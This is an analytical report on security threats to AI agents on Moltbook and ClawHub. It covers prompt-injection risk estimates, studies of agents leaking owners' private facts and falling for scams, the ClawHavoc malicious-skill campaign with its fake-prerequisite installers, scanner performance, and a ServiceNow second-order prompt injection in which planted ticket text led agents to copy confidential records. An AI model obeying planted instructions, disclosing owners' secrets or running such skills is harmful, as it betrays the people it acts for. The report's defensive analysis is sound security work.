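10a Labs has the most trustworthy figure for posts that would harm an agent's owner, because a specialist reviewed the posts behind it. The figure leaves out comments, however, and Li counted 3.86 million of them on Moltbook in the first two weeks, about 17 for every post.

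### A month of reading

A small percentage can still matter to an agent that reads all day. Suppose an agent reads 50 posts a day, picked at random from the 10a Labs collection. The chance that a post is malicious is 3,378 / 228,684, or 1.48%. The chance of meeting at least one in a day is

1 − (1 − 0.0148)^50 ≈ 0.52,

so the agent meets a malicious post on about 52% of days. In 30 days it reads 1,500 posts, about 22 of them malicious.

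Now assume that each malicious post has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent that reads it. The chance that any given post is malicious and also succeeds is 0.0148 × 0.01, or 0.000148. Over 1,500 posts this gives

1 − (1 − 0.000148)^1500 ≈ 0.20.

About 20% of such agents would be compromised within a month. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed success rate:

| Success rate per malicious post | Agents compromised in 30 days |
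|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 10% | 89% |

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the rate on Moltbook. The nearest measurement comes from *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), which tested 169 attacks on a real OpenClaw installation with working test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models the agent used. The 15 attacks sent as group chat messages succeeded against every model, but a Moltbook post reaches an agent as fetched text, more like a web page. So the more relevant figures exclude the chat messages: 3 of the other 154 attacks succeeded against the most resistant model and 35 against the least resistant, or about 2% and 23%.

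Those attacks were also better than most on Moltbook. The researchers wrote them using techniques such as hiding the harmful step at the end of an ordinary-looking task list or inventing a record of approvals for it. *ClawGuard* (2026), a study of defences, found that current models already resist instructions in outside content reasonably well. The 1% figure is probably too high for a strong model reading a typical malicious post, but it is too low for a weak model reading a carefully written one.

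The calculation also assumes that each post is an independent random draw and that whether an agent survives one attack has no bearing on whether it survives the next, but neither is true of Moltbook.

Hostile posts come in bursts. An agent that fetched the newest posts at 16:34 on 31 January could have received 15 copies of the same injection, while one that visited the next morning would have received none. In the extreme case where malicious posts always filled a whole page of 15, the agent in the example would meet them on only about 5% of days, though it would read the same number over the month. A model that ignores the first copy will very likely ignore the rest, so the attacker would not get 15 separate chances.

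Ranking helps a hostile post spread if it reaches the top. Research cited by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Agents that fetch the Hot list get the same few posts on every visit, so a hostile post there would reach nearly all of them repeatedly. Popular posts may also help agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness and 12 discussed attacks. Agents that took part in Moltbook and then modified themselves did at least as well on safety tests as before.

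Agents also differ in how likely they are to obey malicious posts, and this may matter most. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every agent has a 1% chance of obeying each post, or that one agent in a hundred obeys them all and the rest never do. In the second case, about 1% of agents would be compromised after a month, rather than 20%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, because owners choose different models and settings. The example shows how quickly small risks can add up, but it is not an estimate of how many agents have been hijacked.

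### Who writes the posts

Some critics dismissed Moltbook, saying that humans were behind it. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that the agents' conversations were "mostly performative (and some of it's faked)". People can post there. A researcher posed as a bot to do so for Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, and Zenity noted that an owner can dictate a post to OpenClaw word for word.

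Estimates of human involvement on Moltbook differ, partly because they measure different things. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing, judged 87.3% of the sample in *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* to be AI-generated. *Humans on Moltbook*, by propensitylabs, attributed to AI only 52% of comments on posts about seeking power and under 40% of comments on other posts. Both looked at who wrote the text. Li's method instead uses timing to detect whether a person decided when to post, and it classed 54.8% of accounts as human-influenced. GPTZero and Li could both be right, since an AI can write a post that a person told it to make.

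Li made the most careful attempt to identify autonomous accounts, but could classify only the 18% of accounts with at least five posts and had no posts of known origin to check the results against. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including the agents' religion and their manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. After the shutdown in early February, when owners had to reconnect their agents, the share of anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. Zhang and colleagues add that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although software can post at any hour.

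10a Labs argues that its findings do not depend on knowing whether a person, a script or another agent wrote a post. This is correct for the effect of a single post, because the model receives the same text in each case. Human authorship arguably makes a hostile post more worrying, since a person who wants API keys has a use for them.

Whether a language model runs an account matters more for the accounts that receive a prompt injection than for those that post it. An injection works only if a language model reads it, so it can't hijack an account that a script uses only to publish spam. The more of Moltbook's accounts are run by scripts or people, the fewer potential victims it has. Zenity's thousand or so addresses are therefore a better starting point for counting potential victims than the millions of registered accounts, though Zenity regards its figure as a minimum because most agents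 never saw its posts.

Human control also affects how an attack might spread. Tran's worst case is an injection that travels from agent to agent without further help. Zenity saw other agents publish variations of its posts but did not establish whether they did so on their own. The floods of 31 January spread in a much simpler way, through a script that someone ran.

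## Agents that give secrets away in conversation

An agent can leak a secret by writing it in a public post, even without a break-in or a hostile instruction. Researchers who searched Moltbook's public text for keys and passwords found at most several hundred candidates among millions of posts and comments, and could not show that any of them worked. Simulations suggest that agents reveal facts about their owners, such as a name, an employer or an illness, far more readily than keys or passwords.

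### Keys and passwords in public posts

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 232,497 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days. To prepare the collection for publication, they used software to mask personal data. It masked 13,373 items, more than half of them cryptocurrency addresses. It also masked 48 API keys, 140 password-like strings and 7 possible recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of 12 or more ordinary words that restores a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who has the phrase can take the money, and nobody can cancel the phrase.

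In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues searched 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days, then tried to check whether the credentials they found were real.

| Type of credential | Matches | Different strings | Confirmed as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud keys | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Google Cloud keys | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GitHub tokens | 4 | 4 | 0 |
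| Stripe (payment) keys | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Private encryption keys | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Login tokens | 16 | 12 | Could not tell |
| Other API keys | 13 | 12 | Could not tell |
| Passwords | 67 | 55 | Could not tell |

That makes 93 different strings in about eight million posts and comments, which hardly fits the paper's reference to their "widespread presence".

Zhang and colleagues had far less text but reported 572 matches for API keys from 101 accounts, or about one match per 840 posts and comments. Brach and colleagues found one per 51,000, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found one per 308,000. All three collections come from the same site and overlap in time, so most of the difference probably comes from the search patterns.

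### Why a pattern can't identify a live key

An API key is a random string in a known format, often with a fixed prefix. A search pattern can check the format, but only the service that issued the key can confirm whether it works. A sample key from a manual, a cancelled key and a decoy planted by a researcher can look the same as a live one. Language models can also cause false matches by generating realistic keys when they write stories or sample code.

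The patterns in *The Moltbook Files* are also loose. The API key pattern matches "sk-", the start of an OpenAI key, followed by 20 to 100 letters, digits, hyphens or underscores. As printed, it can match from the middle of a word, so it would match the end of "risk-assessment-framework-v2". The password pattern matches whatever follows the word "password" and a separator, which would include "password: required". But the API key pattern misses keys with other prefixes, such as GitHub's, so the true number could be higher or lower than 48. Brach and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions.

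Zerhoudi and colleagues tried some of the keys on the services they appeared to belong to. None worked, but several were already days old by then, and their owners might have cancelled them. The zeros in the table therefore mean that no key worked when the researchers tried it, though some may have worked when agents posted them. A password with no username or site attached can't be tested, and testing one that had them would mean logging in to a stranger's account.

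A loose pattern would still be useful for filtering posts before publication, since a false alarm would only delay a post. Deleting a post afterwards is much less effective. Brach and colleagues list two other public Moltbook collections that contain posts exactly as captured, so a key can remain there after it has disappeared from the site, and its owner still has to cancel it.

### The "Got a Secret?" experiment

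API keys may be rare in posts because agents seldom have a reason to mention them. Facts about an owner come up more naturally, and Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, measured how often agents reveal them. They built an imitation of Moltbook with 124 forums and 2,533 agents, whose characters they took from introductions posted on the real site. Each agent's instructions included a profile of an invented owner, similar to OpenClaw's file about the user, with about 97 facts on subjects such as health, money, work and legal trouble. The profiles contained no API keys, so the experiment provides little evidence of how readily agents share those.

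The researchers first let agents running on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano use the platform freely for 25 simulated days. About 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies (2.2%) revealed something private. The rate was under 2% in forums about memory and agent tools but over 16% in the introductions forum. Agents most often revealed basic identity details, followed by facts about work, schedules and mental health.

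The researchers then froze the platform and placed one agent at a time in a copy of it. They made five versions of the copy. One had no added posts, and the other four had posts in which a made-up agent casually shared details about its human, up to one in every forum. They gave these posts more upvotes than anything else in the same forum, so that an agent browsing popular posts would see them. They tested seven models: the three GPT-5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and preview versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran each model 1,000 times, with ten different owners and between 10 and 50 tool calls per run. In half of the runs, they instructed the agent not to disclose private information.

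The paper reports a leakage rate of 45.3% for OpenAI's models. In the most extreme run it describes, an agent was told to keep facts private but revealed some in 27 of its 29 posts and replies, after reading posts that made sharing them seem normal. The researchers chose this run from 7,000 as an illustration.

The 45.3% is probably too high as an estimate of real privacy violations. GPT-5-nano judged each post by comparing it with the owner's profile, without seeing the forum or the thread, so it could detect that an agent had named its owner's employer but not whether the context made that reasonable. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes its counts as an upper bound. The paper and its project page also define the test differently. In the paper, a post counts if it reveals information in a category such as health, whereas on the project page it must state the whole value of a fact.

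The gap between 2.2% and 45.3% also needs explaining, since both figures come from GPT-5 models or close relatives on the same imitation platform. The added posts may account for some of it, but a fifth of the runs had none. The paper does not compare leakage across the five versions, which would have been the most direct way to test whether the added posts increased it.

### Is leaking contagious?

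The paper's main evidence that agents influence one another comes from the 25-day simulation. Replies leaked secrets 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked, compared with 1.6% when it had not. The increase is given as eightfold in the paper's abstract but as 5.1 times in its introduction.

Much of the increase could come from the forums' topics. Suppose that 5.3% of replies are in forums where 16% of replies leak, the rest are in forums where 1% do, and no reply influences the next. The overall rate is then

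0.053 × 0.16 + 0.947 × 0.01 ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8%, the same as in the simulation. A reply that follows a leak is more likely to be in one of the talkative forums, so its chance of leaking is

(0.053 × 0.16² + 0.947 × 0.01²) / 0.018 ≈ 0.08.

After a clean reply, the chance is about 1.7%. Leaks would therefore seem almost five times as likely after another leak, even if agents never copied one another. The forum sizes in this example are invented, and agents may well copy one another, but the eightfold figure doesn't show how much of the increase comes from copying.

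### An example instead of a command

Priyanshu and colleagues use "social pressure" to mean only that an agent reads posts in which others share private details. Nobody argues with the agent or asks it for anything, whereas Hackerclaw's fake system message gave an order. But a model that has just read ten posts like "my human is a nurse and works nights" is more likely to write a similar one, because models tend to continue the patterns in their input.

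This makes social pressure harder to block. A filter that searches for suspicious commands won't find any. OpenClaw marks outside text with a warning not to obey it, but that doesn't help when the text contains no commands. There may not even be an attacker, since the first agent to overshare might have done so by accident.

An example also gives a thief less control than a command. A thief can use a command to request a particular key and specify where to send it, whereas an example only makes some kinds of disclosure more likely. The personal details an agent reveals this way could help someone impersonate its owner, but they wouldn't unlock an account by themselves.

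### Why telling agents to keep quiet wasn't enough

The instruction not to disclose private information helped every model for which the paper gives exact counts, but only GPT-5 improved dramatically.

| Model | Leaking posts and replies without the instruction | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% |

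The researchers conclude that agents can "go native", adopting the forum's habits over their owners' wishes. They did not test why the instruction failed, but there are several plausible reasons. The instruction is text in the same input as the posts, and it leaves the model to decide what counts as private. An agent introducing itself in a forum where everyone mentions their human's job may not treat the job as private. The agent also has to get this right in every post. If each post has a 5% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak in 29 posts is about 77%.

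More detailed privacy instructions can make agents disclose more. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *AgentSocialBench*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 Mini, on more than 300 scenarios in which agents coordinate on behalf of people. In one scenario, fitness agents plan joint workouts for two users, one of whom has a heart condition. Without privacy instructions, agents revealed between 14% and 29% of the private facts when dealing with another user's agent. Wang and Jiang then gave the agents vaguer wording to use, such as "has some health considerations" in place of a diagnosis. In some settings, this led agents to bring up sensitive subjects they would otherwise not have mentioned. Part of the effect may come from the scoring, which counts a hint as a leak if a reader could infer the fact from it.

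GPT-5's result shows that a simple instruction can prevent most leaks with the right model, but 482 leaks in 500 runs is still nearly one per run.

### Does social engineering work better than prompt injection?

Social engineering means manipulating someone through impersonation, false trust or pressure. Priyanshu and colleagues cite three papers for their claim that social engineering on Moltbook "vastly outperforms prompt injection as an attack vector", but none of the three appears to have measured whether either kind of attack succeeded.

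The claim comes most directly from Zhang and colleagues, who classed 31.9% of the attacks they detected as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection. These percentages measure how common each type was. Another 61.5% were commands for Moltbook's servers, which most people would also consider prompt injection. Counting them that way puts prompt injection ahead, at about 65% to social engineering's 32%. The paper's other evidence is the high scores of some attack posts, but upvotes don't show that any agent obeyed.

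*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* doesn't compare the two. It finds that posts with instruction-like wording attract more warnings from other agents than ordinary posts do. Its authors say they don't know whether any agent carried out the instructions. The remaining paper, by Jiang and colleagues, introduced the topic and toxicity labels that Zerhoudi and colleagues later reused. These labels describe a post's content and don't measure its effect.

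For newer models, the closest thing to a direct test comes from He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*. They gave agents simulated payment, shopping and messaging apps, then had GPT-5.4 play a scammer who talks to the agent over many turns, for instance as a relative who needs money for surgery. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorized payment or leaked sensitive information. In a second round, the scammer also inserted commands such as an order to ignore safety rules. These are some of the results for the 160 Chinese-language tasks:

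| Model | Social engineering alone | With injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |

Adding injected commands to the scam made attacks more successful against eight of the 11 models and less successful against three. The increase was large for GPT-6 and GPT-5.4. He and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the injected text and became more guarded. The results show that social engineering still works against some 2026 models. He and colleagues didn't test injection without the scam, so the results don't show which works better alone.

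A safety instruction cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but attacks with injected commands still succeeded 45% of the time. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests, so some of its resistance to attacks comes from a general tendency to refuse.

In these tests, agents repeatedly entered their owners' credentials into fake login pages. The scammer sent the agent a link to the page, and the agent fetched the credentials from the password manager. Such secrets rarely appear in Moltbook's posts, but here the scammer had given the agent a reason to disclose them.

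The low figure for GPT-6 may not apply to Moltbook, where about 82% of the text is in English, because He and colleagues tested GPT-6 only in Chinese. When they ran GPT-5.4 on the English tasks, social engineering succeeded 43.1% of the time, compared with 18.1% in Chinese.

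## Malicious add-ons in the ClawHub catalogue

A malicious skill is a more reliable way to hijack an agent than a Moltbook post, because the owner installs the skill for the agent to follow, while a post works only if the agent reads and obeys it. In early February 2026, security firms found several hundred malicious skills on ClawHub, most of them near-copies from a single campaign. ClawHub now scans every skill, but some harmful ones still get through.

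### What a skill adds to an agent

Most skills are a single text file with instructions for the agent on how and when to do a task. *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study by OpenClaw and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues), analysed the 67,453 skills public on 31 May 2026. About 20% came with other files, and 10% with program code.

The agent normally works from a short description of each installed skill. When a description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the whole file into the model's input and follows it. It runs any commands in the file, and any scripts that came with the skill, with the same tools and permissions it uses for its owner's orders. A weather skill can therefore read the owner's email password if the agent can.

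Malicious packages in catalogues of shared code such as npm and PyPI have long had the same access, because they also run with the permissions of whoever installs them. But a skill can do harm through instructions in plain English, whereas a package needs harmful code, which a scanner can compare with known malware. The skill's author can write that the agent should include its API keys in a request, and the agent works out how to do it. The agent is also already logged in to its owner's accounts. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can misuse those sessions without a conventional break-in.

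Restricting the agent's tools helps less than one might expect. Some agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which software can ask for the owner's consent before a tool runs. Meller (2026) warns in *From magic to malware* that a skill doesn't have to use MCP, because its text can include terminal commands. Even an agent that can't run commands may recommend one to its owner as "the standard install step".

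### Fake prerequisites

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent did the audit with a human researcher, who checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarizers, automatic updaters and trading bots. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own installation program, to catch people who mistyped it.

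Each skill had a professional-looking description that listed an extra utility as a prerequisite, with a link to get it. On Windows, the link led to an archive containing a program that records keystrokes. The archive was password-protected, so antivirus software couldn't scan its contents. On a Mac, the link led to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The command was encoded, so a reader couldn't see that it fetched a script from the attackers' server. That script installed Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that copies saved passwords, browser logins and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

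Koi describes a person pasting the command, while Unit 42 describes an agent running it. Nobody has reported how often either happened. Unit 42 also found that some of the fake updaters added a scheduled task to the computer, so the attackers kept their access after the owner deleted the skill.

The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two worked as advertised but had one malicious line deep in their code, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever the agent ran a search. Another, rankaj, posed as a weather tool but read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside web address. It is the clearest example of a skill stealing an agent's own credentials, and it did this without malware.

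Meller, who works for the password manager company 1Password, found the fake-prerequisite trick in what was then ClawHub's most downloaded skill. The skill was advertised as a Twitter tool, and its text began with a "required dependency" called openclaw-core. The link to this dependency led to a page with an encoded command, which fetched a script that installed a program. The script also removed the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, so the system's built-in malware check would not examine the program. Meller submitted the program to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files with dozens of antivirus products, which identified it as an infostealer.

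Meller doesn't say how many people downloaded the skill or lost anything. Its place at the top of the list may not show that many people downloaded it, either. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can inflate download counts.

A fake Moltbot extension made news in the same week, but that attack didn't involve ClawHub or need an agent, and the counts below exclude it. The extension appeared as "ClawdBot Agent" in the catalogue for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The real developers had never published an extension, so the name was available. Eriksen (2026), in *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT*, reports that the security company Aikido detected the fake on 27 January. It worked as a coding assistant, but on Windows it also installed a legitimate remote-support program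 every time the editor started. That program connected to the attackers' server and gave them lasting control of the computer (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft quickly removed the extension.

### How many skills were malicious?

Published counts of malicious add-ons for February range from 71 to 1,184, mostly because firms differed in what they counted as malicious and how much they checked by hand.

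| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Straiker, mid-February | 3,505 | 71 | 2.0% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk counted only the 76 skills they had confirmed as malicious by hand, and they didn't have time to review everything their scanners had flagged. The scanners found a critical problem in 534 skills. If the scanners missed little, the true number of malicious skills was between 76 and 534, a range that includes Koi's count of 341. Eight of the 76 were still available when Snyk published its report on 5 February.

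Snyk (2026) found 1,467 skills with a security flaw of any kind, including legitimate skills that only read web pages. Its headline confusingly presents these as "1467 Malicious Payloads" and as prompt injection in 36% of skills. The technical report puts prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) covers a different group, 283 skills that aren't malware but handle keys carelessly because of how they are designed.

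SecurityWeek reported that Straiker, also a security company, found 73 high-risk skills in addition to the 71 malicious ones. Briefly's excerpt of that article, *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack*, includes the total of 3,505.

OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. These skills used the same attack server as ClawHavoc, so the count mostly overlaps with Koi's. The highest count is from the Chinese security company Antiy. According to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, it had traced 1,184 packages to 12 accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to one account. That would be 30% of all the skills Snyk knew of on ClawHub two days earlier, and more than twice the number Snyk's scanners had flagged as critical. Antiy may have counted every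 version of a skill separately.

These counts all measure listings, and one operator can upload hundreds. Koi's list includes dozens of names that differ only in a random ending. The number of listings is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers. It also doesn't show how many people they robbed, and no firm has published a number of victims.

The share in May is low partly because it excludes skills that had already been removed, and an automated system made the judgements. It is therefore not good evidence that attackers lost interest.

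### The bob-p2p skill

In February, an account called BobVonNeumann posed as an AI agent on Moltbook and recommended a malicious skill to other people's agents. Somalkar and Regalado (2026) describe the case in *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, written for Straiker. The skill, bob-p2p, supposedly connected agents to a marketplace where they could buy services from one another. Its publisher had also listed an image-generation skill, which Somalkar and Regalado think was there to build trust.

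The setup script prompted for the secret key or recovery phrase of a wallet on the Solana cryptocurrency network and saved it unencrypted in a settings file. The marketplace accepted only a token called BOB, which agents had to buy on a site where anyone can launch a token. Payments went through two servers that the publisher controlled. One was offline and the other listed no services, so an agent that bought BOB had nothing to spend it on. Public transaction records show that the token's creator had sent money to the server's wallet, which suggests that the same person ran the token and the server.

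Nobody has documented any losses. All the BOB in existence was worth about $2,400, so the scheme was evidently small, although buyers could have lost more if they paid a higher price earlier. The skill's page, ClawHub's *Bob P2P*, shows 1,700 downloads next to the figures "1 current" and "1 all-time", which appear to be installations. If so, crawlers, scanners and curious readers probably account for nearly all the downloads. The one installation may have been Straiker's, since its researchers installed skills in isolated environments to test them.

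Straiker's introduction mentions theft of private keys, but its technical findings show only that the key was stored in plain text. Neither Straiker nor ClawHub's scan reports any code that sent the key to the publisher. An infostealer or another skill could still copy it.

Tran warns that a hijacked Moltbook post could lead an agent to ask its owner for new skills. BobVonNeumann tried something similar with ordinary advertising. Regalado called the method "infinitely repeatable and scalable" in SC Media's *Novel AI agent-powered crypto scam uncovered*. It is easy to repeat, but there is no evidence that it persuaded any agent.

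### ClawHub's screening

At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. The developers admitted that they received too many submissions to review, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*. After the February reports, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal and made O'Reilly, who had found the open Moltbook database, its lead security adviser.

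ClawHub now packs each new skill into an archive and computes a fingerprint of it. If VirusTotal doesn't already have a result for that fingerprint, ClawHub uploads the whole archive there. Antivirus products check it for known malware, and a language model reads the text and scripts and summarizes what they do. Under the original rules, ClawHub approved a skill automatically if the model classified it as benign, added a warning if it was suspicious, and blocked downloads if it was malicious. ClawHub repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw said the scans would not catch everything, particularly harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

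ClawHub later added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do, and a scan for risky patterns in code. Another language model, usually GPT-5.5, uses all the results to give the final verdict. In the May data, it classified 61.9% of skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious.

More than a third of the catalogue carries a warning, which makes the warnings hard to use. Bob-p2p was labelled suspicious, but so was a Roku television remote control written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which had some poorly explained features. An owner who ignores the warning on the Roku skill has little reason to heed the one on Bob-p2p. However, the warnings often concern real risks. According to ClawHub's page for the MoltbotDen Marketplace skill, all 64 antivirus products rated it clean, but SkillSpector warned that it lets an agent spend money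 and delete listings without asking.

The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills by all three. They conclude that each scanner detects different dangers, which is plausible, but one of their main examples is weak. They report that SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, but the other 192 had no SkillSpector result, so it flagged all 14 that had one.

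Unit 42 looked for skills that had escaped the screening between February and May, and found five. Two published on 17 May used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install a Mac infostealer, and one of them had passed the automatic audit. Another contained known malware in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog, a software company, had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

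The remaining two contained no malware. One gave financial advice and directed the agent to use the publisher's affiliate links, which the agent fetched from an outside site each time. The publisher could change the recommendations without altering the skill that ClawHub had scanned. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a token launch in which the operator bought first at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

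### Detection rates and false alarms

Unit 42's cases show that scanners miss some malicious skills, but not what share they miss. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured that share for malicious tools written by language models. The researchers had models write Python tools that each did one of 13 kinds of harm, such as stealing files, deleting data or overloading the processor. A separate program ran each tool to confirm that it did the harm, and rejected tools that were too similar to earlier ones. Safety training didn't stop the models from writing these tools. With commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, a working tool cost one to four cents.

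The researchers made 1,300 standalone malicious tools and hid the same kinds of code in 5,727 real ones. They then ran six scanners on these and on harmless tools from 1,147 code repositories. Averaged over the 13 kinds of harm, the results were:

| Scanner | Caught, standalone | Caught, hidden in real tools | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
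| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

The high detection rates are of little use because they came with so many false alarms. Hu and colleagues report a combined accuracy of 81.4% for the six scanners, but 86% of the test material was malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher.

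Most skills in a real catalogue are harmless, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious and that the rates for hidden code apply. Using all six scanners would catch 92 of the 100 but also flag about 6,500 harmless skills, or about 70 for every malicious one caught. Cisco's scanner alone would catch 37 and raise about 60 false alarms, few enough for a small team to check by hand. VirusTotal would raise no false alarms but would probably miss all 100 malicious skills.

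This test is harsher than actual conditions on ClawHub. Hu and colleagues used only VirusTotal's antivirus products, whereas ClawHub also uses language models to check each skill. Antivirus products mostly detect known malware, and every tool in the test was new. Real attackers have often reused old malware, and VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious. These figures don't give a detection rate, because ClawHub's judgement was partly based on VirusTotal's result. Some of the simulated harms are also ambiguous, since many legitimate programs use the processor heavily for five seconds.

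The scanners did better at catching the kind of theft that rankaj committed, reading a local file and sending it to an outside server. Cisco's scanner caught 93% of the standalone tools and 80% of the hidden ones, but VirusTotal caught one of the 200 it checked.

The test also covers only code, while most skills on ClawHub contain only text. Snyk's scanners check both, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that the scanners for critical problems caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills with no false alarms. But the researchers had found those malicious skills by reviewing what the same scanners flagged, so a high score was almost guaranteed. The harmless skills in their test were the 100 most popular in another catalogue, which are probably easier to recognise as harmless than an average skill on ClawHub.

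## Attacks on company and personal agents, 2025 to 2026

Hostile Moltbook posts and malicious skills mostly threaten people who run their own agents. But researchers have also broken into agents that large companies build and sell, including ServiceNow's workplace assistant and Meta's Muse, a personal agent with millions of users. The ServiceNow attack used prompt injection, while the attack on Muse exploited ordinary software flaws and gave the researchers much more control.

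### A ServiceNow ticket with hidden orders

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle internal requests, such as an employee's ticket about a broken laptop. The software's AI component, Now Assist, provides agents that can summarise tickets, update records and send emails.

These agents can call on one another. If one of them can't finish a task, a component called the Orchestrator finds a more suitable agent in the same team. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, traced this ability to three default settings: the standard language models support it, agents published to the same chat channel automatically join one team, and each published agent is visible to the rest. Administrators often create a team without realising it.

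Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, tested how someone with few permissions could exploit this. Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also created an ordinary user account that could file tickets but not read other people's.

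As that user, Costello filed a ticket and wrote instructions in its description field for any agent that read it. Before doing its normal work, the agent was to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, or find another agent to do so if it couldn't. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it enlisted the second, which copied the confidential text. The ordinary user could then read that text by opening the ticket.

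ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used planted text to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection because the text the attacker stores takes effect later, when someone with more permissions has an agent read it. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent.

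ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello in November saying "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Not every ServiceNow customer was necessarily exposed, because the attack works only if the agents' tools run without a person's approval, a setting customers can change for each tool. AppOmni reports that the planted ticket worked, but not how many attempts it took.

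### The confused deputy problem

Computer scientists call this kind of failure a confused deputy. A program with more authority than the attacker uses that authority on the attacker's behalf. In the textbook example, a compiler, which turns source code into working software, had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

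The agents in the ServiceNow test were confused deputies because, by default, they act with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator.

| Step | Who wanted it | Whose permissions applied |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the new ticket | Administrator | Administrator's |
| A second agent reads the confidential ticket | Attacker | Administrator's |
| The second agent copies the text into the new ticket | Attacker | Administrator's |
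| The attacker opens the new ticket | Attacker | Attacker's |

ServiceNow's access rules worked correctly at every step. They would have stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket directly, but the administrator was allowed to read it, and so were agents acting for the administrator. The rules could not take into account who had written the instruction.

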